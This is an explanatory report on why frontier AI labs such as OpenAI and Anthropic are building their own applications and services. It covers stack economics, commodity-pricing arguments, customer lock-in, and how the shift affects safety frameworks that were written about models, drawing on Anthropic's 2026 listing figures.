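# Frontier AI labs moving into applications: why they do it and what it does to safety governance

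## What does it mean for an AI lab to move up the stack?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). OpenAI's first commercial product, in 2020, was access to a model, which other firms used to build their own products. The labs now also sell finished products, including chatbots, coding agents and tools for lawyers and bankers, along with teams of engineers who install the software inside a client's business. Many of these compete with products from firms that buy model access from the same lab. This shift matters for safety because the labs wrote their main public safety commitments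 about models, and many people now use those models through products that the labs themselves design, price and police.

### The layers and the terms

Engineers describe an AI service as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. The bottom layer is chips and data centres. The model layer, above it, involves training general-purpose models and selling access to them. The application layer, at the top, consists of the finished products people use, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a legal research tool. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* counts chips and data centres separately, which makes four layers. A lab moves up the stack when it begins to sell applications as well as models. Economists call this vertical integration, which means that one company operates at two or more layers of the same supply chain. Google already works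 at every layer, from its own chips to its office software. Labs also move down the stack, as OpenAI is doing with a custom chip, but that has more to do with the cost of computing than with who owns the product.

Outside developers use a lab's model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the lab's servers, which run the model and send back the text it generates. The developers never receive a copy of the model. The lab charges by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and usually charges more for the tokens the model generates than for those it receives.

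A model on its own only turns text into more text. To fix a bug in a program, it needs surrounding software that shows it the right files, runs the commands it proposes, feeds back the results and repeats the process. This software is called the harness, and a model running in such a loop is an agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* says a harness manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also calls the company's own coding product a harness, "the layer around the model that provides the tools". The harness usually controls the agent's permissions too, such as which folders it may access and whether it must ask before deleting something. So two products that use the same model can differ a good deal in how much damage they can do.

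A first-party application is a product that a lab builds on its own model and sells, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code.

### Three ways up

The broadest move is the horizontal product, a general assistant for anyone with any task, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It takes a little business from many specialists without targeting any one of them.

AI labs have built products for single trades, first coding and then law, finance and design. These products require specialist knowledge that labs don't already have. OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers in 2025 to train its financial products, according to Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026). In May 2026, Anthropic launched agents that review balance sheets and draft pitch decks. Rogo, a startup that already sells such tools to banks, runs on models from both companies. Its chief executive told Semafor that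 the labs "frankly, don't understand investment banking", though he has a commercial interest in saying so. It is more telling that a banker said Rogo was already part of how colleagues worked, whatever OpenAI might release.

Turning a general agent into a specialised one can take very little software. A plugin, which is a small add-on, is enough to specialise it in contract review. The menu beside Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* lists offerings for legal departments, banks, hospitals, governments and schoolteachers, all built on the same family of models.

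The third move is into services, where the lab's engineers go into a client's organisation and build AI into its work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a network of physician practices, where engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurance authorisations. OpenAI (2026) describes a typical job at its equivalent company as beginning with a diagnosis of where AI would create the most value. The client's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. In this kind of work the lab helps decide which tasks the AI takes over, which it does not do when it only sells API access.

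### One coding request, two routes

Suppose a developer wants an AI to find and fix a bug that stops customers with an apostrophe in their surname from logging in. The developer could use an independent tool that buys access to a Claude model from Anthropic, or Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Cursor was the best-known independent tool of this kind until June 2026, when SpaceX, the parent of the AI lab xAI, bought the company that makes it for $60 billion in stock. Zed, another code editor, works in a similar way.

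The two routes differ first in price. In February 2025 Anthropic charged API customers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its new model, according to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. If the agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 over the whole job, the list price is 60 cents for input and 15 cents for output, or 75 cents in total. The tool maker owes Anthropic that amount whatever the developer pays, and has to account for it when setting its own price. On the lab's route, Anthropic sets the only price the developer pays, and no one owes an API fee. Anthropic's own expense is the cost of computing time, which outsiders don't know.

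Next, somebody has to write the instructions that accompany the developer's request, such as how to search the code, when to run tests and what to leave alone. On the independent route, the tool maker writes them. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that the company's servers assemble the final prompt even for customers who bring their own API key. On the lab's route, Anthropic both trains the model and writes the harness, so it can fit each to the other.

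Using an independent tool also exposes the developer's code to more companies, because both the tool maker and the lab handle it. Zed's *Privacy and Security* says the company's agreements with model providers forbid them to train on users' code or keep it, except that code may be kept for models a provider has marked for safety retention, such as Anthropic's "Covered Models". With Claude Code, the request goes directly to Anthropic, which promises commercial customers that it will not train generative models on their code or prompts unless they opt in. But a lab can learn from a product without training on anyone's code. Anthropic said at launch that its goal for Claude Code was to understand how developers use Claude for coding, so as to inform later models.

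The routes differ most in their safeguards. When a request comes through an independent tool, Anthropic controls what it trained the model to refuse and any filters it runs on API traffic, and it can cut off the tool maker. It can also write conditions into the contract. Through the exception in Zed's agreements, a lab's safety rule reaches the users of another company's product. The tool maker controls the harness and its permissions. It cannot retrain Claude, but it can switch to a rival's model or train its own, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 from an openly available Chinese model. When the product is the lab's own, one company can change the model, the filters and the permission screen in a single release. OpenAI has gone further in its work agent, where its most advanced models review important actions in connected tools before the agent takes them, according to *ChatGPT is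 now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Client administrators still decide which tools the agent may connect to and what it may do in them.

Finally, suppose the fix wipes the customer table. A developer who used an independent tool complains to the tool maker, which has its own contract with the lab, and the two companies can argue about whether the prompt or the model was to blame. A developer who used Claude Code complains to Anthropic, which can't pass the complaint to another company because it makes both the tool and the model.

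The lab also decides whether independent companies can keep building applications on its models. Brookings quotes commercial terms in which Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". OpenAI and Google have narrower bans on using their services or outputs to develop competing models. These bans cover distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

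### From API to superapp, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI opened its API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020) and that September called it the company's first commercial product (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI gave two reasons for selling access instead of publishing its models, and both still recur throughout this subject. Sales would pay for research, and a lab can adjust access to an API when someone misuses it but cannot recall a published model. OpenAI admitted approved customers first and planned to widen access over time. People now use the term "staged access" for releasing a model, or some of its abilities, first or only to approved users.

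ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and brought a lab's own product to the general public. Claude Code came out on 24 February 2025 (Willison 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Anthropic introduced it as a limited research preview in a post that also quoted praise for the underlying model from Cursor, a coding-tool maker that Claude Code would soon compete with. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held over 70% of it, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited by Brookings.

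Anthropic's new office tools alarmed investors in early 2026. According to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, the company announced 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on Friday 30 January. One was a legal plugin for reviewing contracts, tracking compliance and sorting non-disclosure agreements. The following Tuesday, 3 February, LegalZoom's shares fell 19.7%, RELX's 14% and Wolters Kluwer's about 13%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and the news agency, was down nearly 18%, though Goodman puts its loss at about 15%.

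These falls show that investors had come to see a lab's product launch as a threat to companies well outside AI research, but they don't measure what the plugins could do. Thomson Reuters had already lost about 22% in 2025, and advertising companies, which sell nothing like a legal database, fell on the same day. "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later," a portfolio manager told Reuters. Brookings also thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, because most law and finance firms will still want an outside vendor to check the software they use for consequential work.

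On 4 May 2026 Anthropic announced a new services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, for mid-sized clients that lack their own engineers. On 11 May OpenAI launched a services business called the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns. The company started with more than $4 billion of initial investment and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July it added a second purchase, Northslope, which took its planned workforce into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

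Meanwhile the products began to merge, and a tool for programmers became a product for many kinds of work. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that acts across a user's files and applications and can work on a project for hours. It uses the technology behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI folded the separate Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day. OpenAI said more than 5 million people were using Codex every week by then, over a million of them for work outside software development.

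Anthropic did the same on 16 September, when it merged Claude's chat with Cowork. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as part of a push to build a "superapp". Anthropic also added tools for documents and slides, and brought Claude Design, its product for visual work, into the chat window. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat And Cowork Into One Unified Assistant* (2026), users had found it frustrating to choose a tool for each task, so the software now determines what a task requires. In early November, OpenAI told users by email that it would merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs on the desktop and keep Codex separate, starting with a test among selected users, according to PCQuest's *One ChatGPT window, fewer tabs*. The mergers are convenient, and they also mean that people ask questions in the same window where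 an agent can edit files and act on websites.

### Safety frameworks written about models

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The details differ, but each framework uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The lab tests its new models for signs of such abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the lab is supposed to have the matching protections, such as security against model theft and filters against misuse, ready before it goes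 further.

There were good reasons to write these policies about models. A model's dangerous knowledge and skills come mostly from training, and every application built on it inherits them, so one round of tests can cover thousands of products that the lab will never see. Some of the danger also exists before there is any product, because someone could steal an unreleased model. Timing probably played a part too, since in 2023 a lab's typical product was a chat window with a model behind it, and there was much less harness for a policy to cover.

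Under its 2020 rules, OpenAI reviewed each outside application before it could go live on the API. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. By contrast, when Anthropic launched Claude Code alongside a new model in 2025, it pointed readers to a detailed breakdown of its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations of the model. It mentioned no separate review of the agent, which could edit a developer's files and run commands, though it may well have carried one out internally.

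When other companies owned the applications, the lab was responsible for the model and the developer for the product, and the lab could refuse to supply a developer whose product looked dangerous. When a lab owns the product, there is no outside supplier that could refuse to provide the model. The company that tests the model also writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and depends on its sales.

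## Why do labs build applications rather than only sell access to models?

The main economic reason for building applications is that selling model access may not stay profitable. Several companies sell models of similar quality and customers can easily switch between them, so no seller can charge much more than its costs for long. A product that people have built their work around is harder to replace. Labs also build products to learn how people use their models, to reach customers directly and to keep up with each other. The economic reason is weaker for a lab that stays well ahead of its rivals, because it can charge a premium for the model itself, as the leading labs still did in 2026.

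### The commodity argument

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapur, a visiting fellow there, give the fullest version of the argument in their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*. They expect that once the industry matures, competition will push the price of running a model towards its marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more token. They warn against inferring this from any single quarter's accounts.

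The claim rests on a result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two labs sell identical tokens that cost each of them $2 per million to produce, and both charge $5. If one lab drops its price to $4.90, every customer moves to it. The other lab then charges $4.80, and the cuts continue until both charge $2, because any further cut would lose money. The paradox is that two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. At that price, each lab covers the cost of running its model but has nothing left to pay for training it.

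Real markets seldom work like this, because products differ or customers can't easily switch suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur accept that, but think model access meets the conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how close they are. For a growing share of tasks, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough. The labs also have similar costs, because new training methods spread quickly between them. Railways often had local monopolies, but every lab can serve customers almost anywhere. The labs are unlikely to collude to keep prices up, because cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut them. Switching is also easy, because routing software lets a customer send the same request to any provider.

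The last premise holds up well for API customers. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model. In a post quoted by the investor Tunguz, Lindy said the switch saved it millions of dollars and improved performance on many of its main tasks. The premise that models are alike is more doubtful, given the labs' margins, discussed below.

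Narayanan and Kapur don't think high sales volume would make up for low margins. They assume that AI companies must recover $4–8 trillion of infrastructure investment over five years and keep 5% of revenue as profit, a higher margin than most airlines earn. The industry would then need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue, the upper end of which is about a quarter of world GDP. Five years is a short time to recover the cost of buildings and power connections, though less so for chips.

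Railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation all needed heavy investment in infrastructure. American railway capital returned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Once capacity caught up, competition reduced margins and many companies went bankrupt. Telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years in the late 1990s, after which prices crashed and roughly $2 trillion of market value was lost. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, often too little to cover their cost of capital, while businesses of every kind profit from cheap flights.

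Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are partial exceptions. Cloud providers made leaving expensive through fees for moving data out, contracts that commit customers to a level of spending, and managed services that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. So an infrastructure business can keep its margins if it has few competitors or if it becomes more like software, where gross margins have stayed at 75% or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that any lab will get a monopoly, so labs would have to become more like software businesses to keep their margins.

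The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. The six industries were chosen because they resemble AI, so they aren't a representative sample. Two exceptions out of six is also a lot, and those two are the industries most like AI. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton thinks railway, electricity and telecom companies failed to keep the value they created mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, those three industries are poor guides to what lightly regulated AI labs can charge.

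### What prices and margins show

The cost of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures in an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

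So OpenAI cut prices on the models closest to cheap rivals and kept the price of its best model unchanged. By September, competition was lowering flagship prices too. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% and that the two labs released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. Anthropic had also cancelled a planned price rise for its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The bug fix that cost 75 cents at February 2025 list prices would cost 50 cents on Sonnet 5 if it took the same number of tokens.

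None of this proves that margins are shrinking, because costs have fallen too. Narayanan and Kapur make this point and note that cheaper tokens may raise total spending if people use many more of them. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts partly to efficiency gains. Price per token is also a poor measure of what a customer pays, since a more expensive model may need fewer attempts. In tests reported in Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish news article, Claude Opus 5 on a medium setting and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its highest setting had about the same results and cost per task.

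Open-weight models trail closed models by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by AFP. This has shifted usage on Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models. Open models processed more than half of the text there in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers seem to have moved easy work to cheap models while still paying for expensive ones to do hard work. Semafor's *AI price war begins* describes customers doing this deliberately and saving up to 95%. At the time, Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4.

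The best evidence against the commodity argument is in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left about 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents, which is still more than a seller of commodities keeps. These figures combine API sales with Anthropic's own products, so we can't tell from them what the API earns by itself. But the API brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, by Narayanan and Kapur's account, so it was probably very profitable too. Qiu, in *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, goes further and calls the commodity thesis broken, citing an estimate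 by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on running models rose from 38% to over 70% within months.

A shortage of computing capacity may explain much of this. In the Bertrand model, a lab that cuts its price can serve every customer it attracts. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and a lab in that position gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and better algorithms to end it. Today's accounts can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how fast capacity grows compared with demand over the next several years.

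Much of that capacity is already on order. AFP reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026, but only about six years at its faster third-quarter pace. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that an amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. The published totals differ partly because some include contracts that Anthropic could cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The bill for the 12 months after September 2026 is easier to judge, at about $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's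 revenue at the third-quarter rate.

These contracts make the commodity trap more dangerous. If Anthropic must pay for a server anyway, serving one more customer on it costs almost nothing extra, so in a slump it would do better to sell tokens at nearly any price than to leave the server idle. Airlines discount empty seats for the same reason. Labs can't avoid the risk by ordering less, either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how they often have to buy capacity before they know the demand, and a lab that buys too little loses customers to its rivals. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it isn't close to running out of money. But its bills stretch years ahead and competitors may match its model within months, which gives it a strong reason to want customers who stay.

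### A worked example

To see where the profit goes when one company makes the model and another makes the application, suppose that people buy Q = 100 − P units of an AI application at price P. Each unit uses tokens that cost 20 to produce, and the application has no other costs.

If one firm owns both layers and has no rivals, its profit is (P − 20)(100 − P). Profit is highest when the price is halfway between the firm's cost, 20, and the price at which nobody buys, 100. The firm charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, for a total profit of 1,600.

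If the firm is instead split into two monopolists, the model seller sets a token price, which is the application seller's cost. The application seller's best price is again halfway between its cost and 100, so it sells (100 − token price) ÷ 2 units. Knowing this, the model seller does best by charging 60, so the application seller charges 80 and sells only 20 units. The model seller earns 20 × 40 = 800 and the application seller earns 20 × 20 = 400. Users pay more than before, and the two firms together earn 1,200 instead of 1,600. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

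| Market | Price to users | Units sold | Model seller earns | Application seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm owns both layers | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for both layers | (same firm) |
| Separate monopolists | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Many models, one application | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| One model, many applications | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Many of both | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Many of both, switching costs a user 15 per unit | 35 | 65 | 0 | 975 |

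Avoiding double marginalisation is a good reason to integrate, since both the firm and its users gain. Something like double marginalisation probably exists in the market for coding tools. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. A tool maker that buys tokens near list price pays most of that margin before adding its own, while Anthropic can price its own tool without the first margin. But the model seller could fix the problem without integrating, by charging a flat fee and supplying tokens at cost. The argument also requires market power at both layers, which is inconsistent with the commodity argument.

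In the third row, the model market is competitive and the application market isn't. Tokens sell for 20, the model seller earns nothing and the application seller collects the whole 1,600. Narayanan and Kapur fear that labs will end up in the model seller's position. In the fourth row, the conditions are reversed, and a lab with the only good model can take the whole 1,600 through its token price without building an application.

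Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* also concludes, without algebra, that a lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup and that labs that are nearly tied should sell products. A lab with a narrow lead might keep its best model for its own products so that rivals have to build theirs on older ones. This would probably destroy the lab's API revenue, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed the plan. According to Narayanan and Kapur, the researcher Nathan Lambert nonetheless predicts that frontier labs will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products.

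Building an application doesn't guarantee a lab the 1,600, however. If its application is only as good as the existing one and users can switch freely, Bertrand competition applies just as it does to models: the two firms undercut each other until the price is 20 and both earn nothing, as in the fifth row. The firms can earn a profit only if customers lose something by leaving. Suppose each user already relies on one application, and switching would cost that user the equivalent of 15 per unit in lost history, retraining and broken connections. Even if a rival charges 20, the current supplier can then charge 35, sell 65 units and earn 975.

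Even that may overstate the application seller's gain. If firms know that a customer will be worth 975 once attached, they will spend some of that money on discounts to win the customer. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think this is already happening. They say alliances such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic price aggressively while businesses are choosing suppliers, and count on switching costs to keep them later.

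### Making customers costly to lose

Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways for a lab to make it harder for customers to switch, some of which work much better today than others. The most promising is to surround the model with things specific to one customer, such as its documents, the agent's memory of past work and the workflows staff have built. The customer can still replace the model, but the rest is awkward to move. The extreme case is an agent sold as a digital worker. Narayanan and Kapur see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company. An agent that works with every team would absorb much of what a company knows. They warn that it could become an employee nobody can fire, and they expect companies to resist it for that reason.

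Long contracts and prepaid credits also make it harder for customers to leave, but large buyers negotiate the terms and competition authorities can easily spot such arrangements. Marketplaces have done little to keep customers so far. OpenAI's GPT store never became popular, and Claude's plugins offer too little to stop anyone from switching. Habit may keep more customers than contracts or marketplaces do. People learn one vendor's tools and lose practice at doing the work unaided. Some become attached to a model's manner, and protests from such users led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Where quality is hard to check, as with legal or strategic advice, buyers tend to stay with a brand they trust.

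The evidence that customers are locked in is mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, says a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that Claude Code is built so deeply into companies' systems for testing and releasing software that a better model wouldn't replace it. But *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that businesses were using several AI suppliers at once, probably because they had been locked in to earlier software.

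Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes this to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If so, customers were still choosing on model quality. But revenue kept rising, so the slowdown is also consistent with existing customers staying while fewer new ones arrived.

### What else a lab gains from the product

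Usage data is the most commonly cited benefit of building applications, but people often overstate its value. In web search, every click helped improve the results for the next user, which made the leader hard to catch. *Contested Ground* found that generative AI largely lacks such feedback loops. Businesses have been reluctant to let labs train on their documents or on records of their agents' work, though Narayanan and Kapur think one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start a loop. Labs do learn more about how people use their models when they build the product themselves. A lab that sells API access sees the request and the reply, while one that makes a coding tool can also see whether the user kept the change, undid it or gave up. This can guide how the lab trains later models.

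A lab can also train a model and its harness together. A model trained with the same search and editing tools it will use at work should make fewer mistakes with them. The clearest public examples come from application companies that started with a product and then trained a model for it. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi 2.6, training it further on examples of the work. On 100 legal tasks from Harvey's own benchmark, the share that the model passed completely rose from 11% to 15%, against 14% for Claude Opus. The one-point difference from Opus isn't meaningful, but the run cost $84, compared with $954 for Opus. Cursor did something similar when it built Composer. Fitting model and product together therefore seems to be worthwhile, but companies other than labs can do it too.

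Companies that already have users can distribute new products more easily. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and OpenAI can offer them a new tool without paying another company to reach them. At Anthropic, more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Google and Microsoft have an even stronger advantage. When Gemini is included in Google Workspace, or Copilot in Microsoft 365, customers get no separate bill for AI, and a standalone product looks expensive by comparison.

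Owning the product also gives a lab more control over the cost of each task. An agent working on a large program sends the same files to the model repeatedly. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $5 per million input tokens, sending 100,000 tokens of code 20 times costs $10. If the server keeps its work from the first reading, each later one costs a tenth as much, and the total falls to about $1.45. The harness has to arrange the text so that the server can reuse that work. It can also send simple steps to a smaller model or limit how long the model reasons.

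Independent developers can use all these methods, but they save money at list prices, while the lab saves computing time. When capacity is short, the lab can use that time for research or for other customers. Anthropic uses one shared pool of computing capacity for training, research and serving customers, so time saved in Claude Code is available for other work.

Selling access also helps competitors copy the model. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and these customers probably include AI labs training on Claude's answers. If a lab sold only finished products, its model would be harder to copy at scale, but competitors could still train on the answers those products show.

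### Rivalry between the labs

Even a lab that preferred to sell only models would have to respond when another lab went after its customers. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Coding was a major reason those customers chose Anthropic.

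OpenAI's overhaul of ChatGPT followed within months. In June the Financial Times reported, citing several former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources towards large corporate accounts and competition with Anthropic. According to The News International's *OpenAI eyes major ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing* (2026), which relays the report, Codex would get more staff and a more prominent place, and new prompts in ChatGPT would steer people towards coding tools, image generation and partners such as Canva and Booking.com. Most Codex users pay, whereas ChatGPT had just over 50 million consumer subscribers among its 900 million users. Besides Anthropic's success, the planned stock-market listing gave OpenAI a reason to raise revenue. In July OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, which fits the report.

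More competitors have arrived since. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released new low-priced models within eight days in July, and suggested there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three. That strengthens the case for building products, but more companies will also have a good model and a reason to build the same products. OpenAI and Anthropic then have to compete with other labs, software companies such as Microsoft, and startups that can use whichever model is cheapest.

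### Leads, specialists and the cost of entry

Many people in the industry doubt that labs need applications to survive, or that labs will be good at them. A better model does earn a premium, as the 85 cents shows, but only briefly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and open models are about four months behind. A lab can survive on this premium as long as it keeps producing better models and customers keep needing them. Narayanan and Kapur call this an upgrade treadmill and expect it to slow.

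Anthropic appears to be betting that it won't. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A lab that pulled far ahead this way would be in the fourth row of the table and could charge what it liked for its model. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a jump highly implausible but leave their reasons to a longer paper. Their argument depends heavily on this judgement, so readers who expect AI to speed up AI research will find the essay less convincing.

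Doubts about labs entering specialist trades concern knowledge more than price. Rogo's chief executive says there is "so much to build outside of the core model intelligence", and his company has dozens of bankers working with its customers. OpenAI's hiring of former bankers supports him, since it wouldn't have needed them if the model were enough. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue more broadly that the hard part of adopting AI is organisational. They expect hardware suppliers and the firms that put AI to work inside businesses to make most of the money, leaving little for labs. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about where the money will be, but reply that labs can become firms that put AI to work, as Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting with their new services companies.

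That reply is fair, but it suggests that the labs' future business will be less like selling software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas each engineer sent to a hospital network earns a salary and can work for only one client at a time. Each new trade takes similar effort to enter, and Semafor describes competing in banking as requiring a lot of people and capital. A lab that entered law, medicine, insurance and accounting this way would have to pay staff in each field and compete with firms that started earlier and can buy almost the same models. Coding was unusually easy to enter because the labs' own engineers were expert users and could tell at once whether the product worked.

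## How has the move changed where labs' money comes from?

The labs now earn a lot of money from their own products, but this hasn't replaced model sales. OpenAI already got most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions in 2024, and has since added advertising and more places where customers can buy its models. Anthropic started out mainly selling models to other companies and now earns money from its own applications too. It's hard to say how much, because the revenue breakdown reported from its accounts is by how customers pay rather than by whose application they use.

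### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence on where labs' money comes from is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its listing prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so outsiders know much less about its finances.

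| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about −$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$567 million |

The annual figures come from Financial Express, and those for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The two quarters add up to the $16.29 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. The 2026 figures are less certain because US rules require audited accounts for the full years in a prospectus but allow unaudited ones for later quarters.

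The operating result measures whether customers' payments cover the cost of running the business, including research. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in spring 2026, when computing costs equalled 48% of revenue, down from 251% in early 2025, but then returned to a loss. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't show that customers' payments stopped covering the cost of their use.

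Headlines about the filing often led with a much larger number, an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that has almost nothing to do with whether selling AI is profitable. The charge was mostly on notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss.

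Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. Those spending at least $100,000 a year brought in $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of the total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue. No customer passed 10% in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest provided about a quarter in total.

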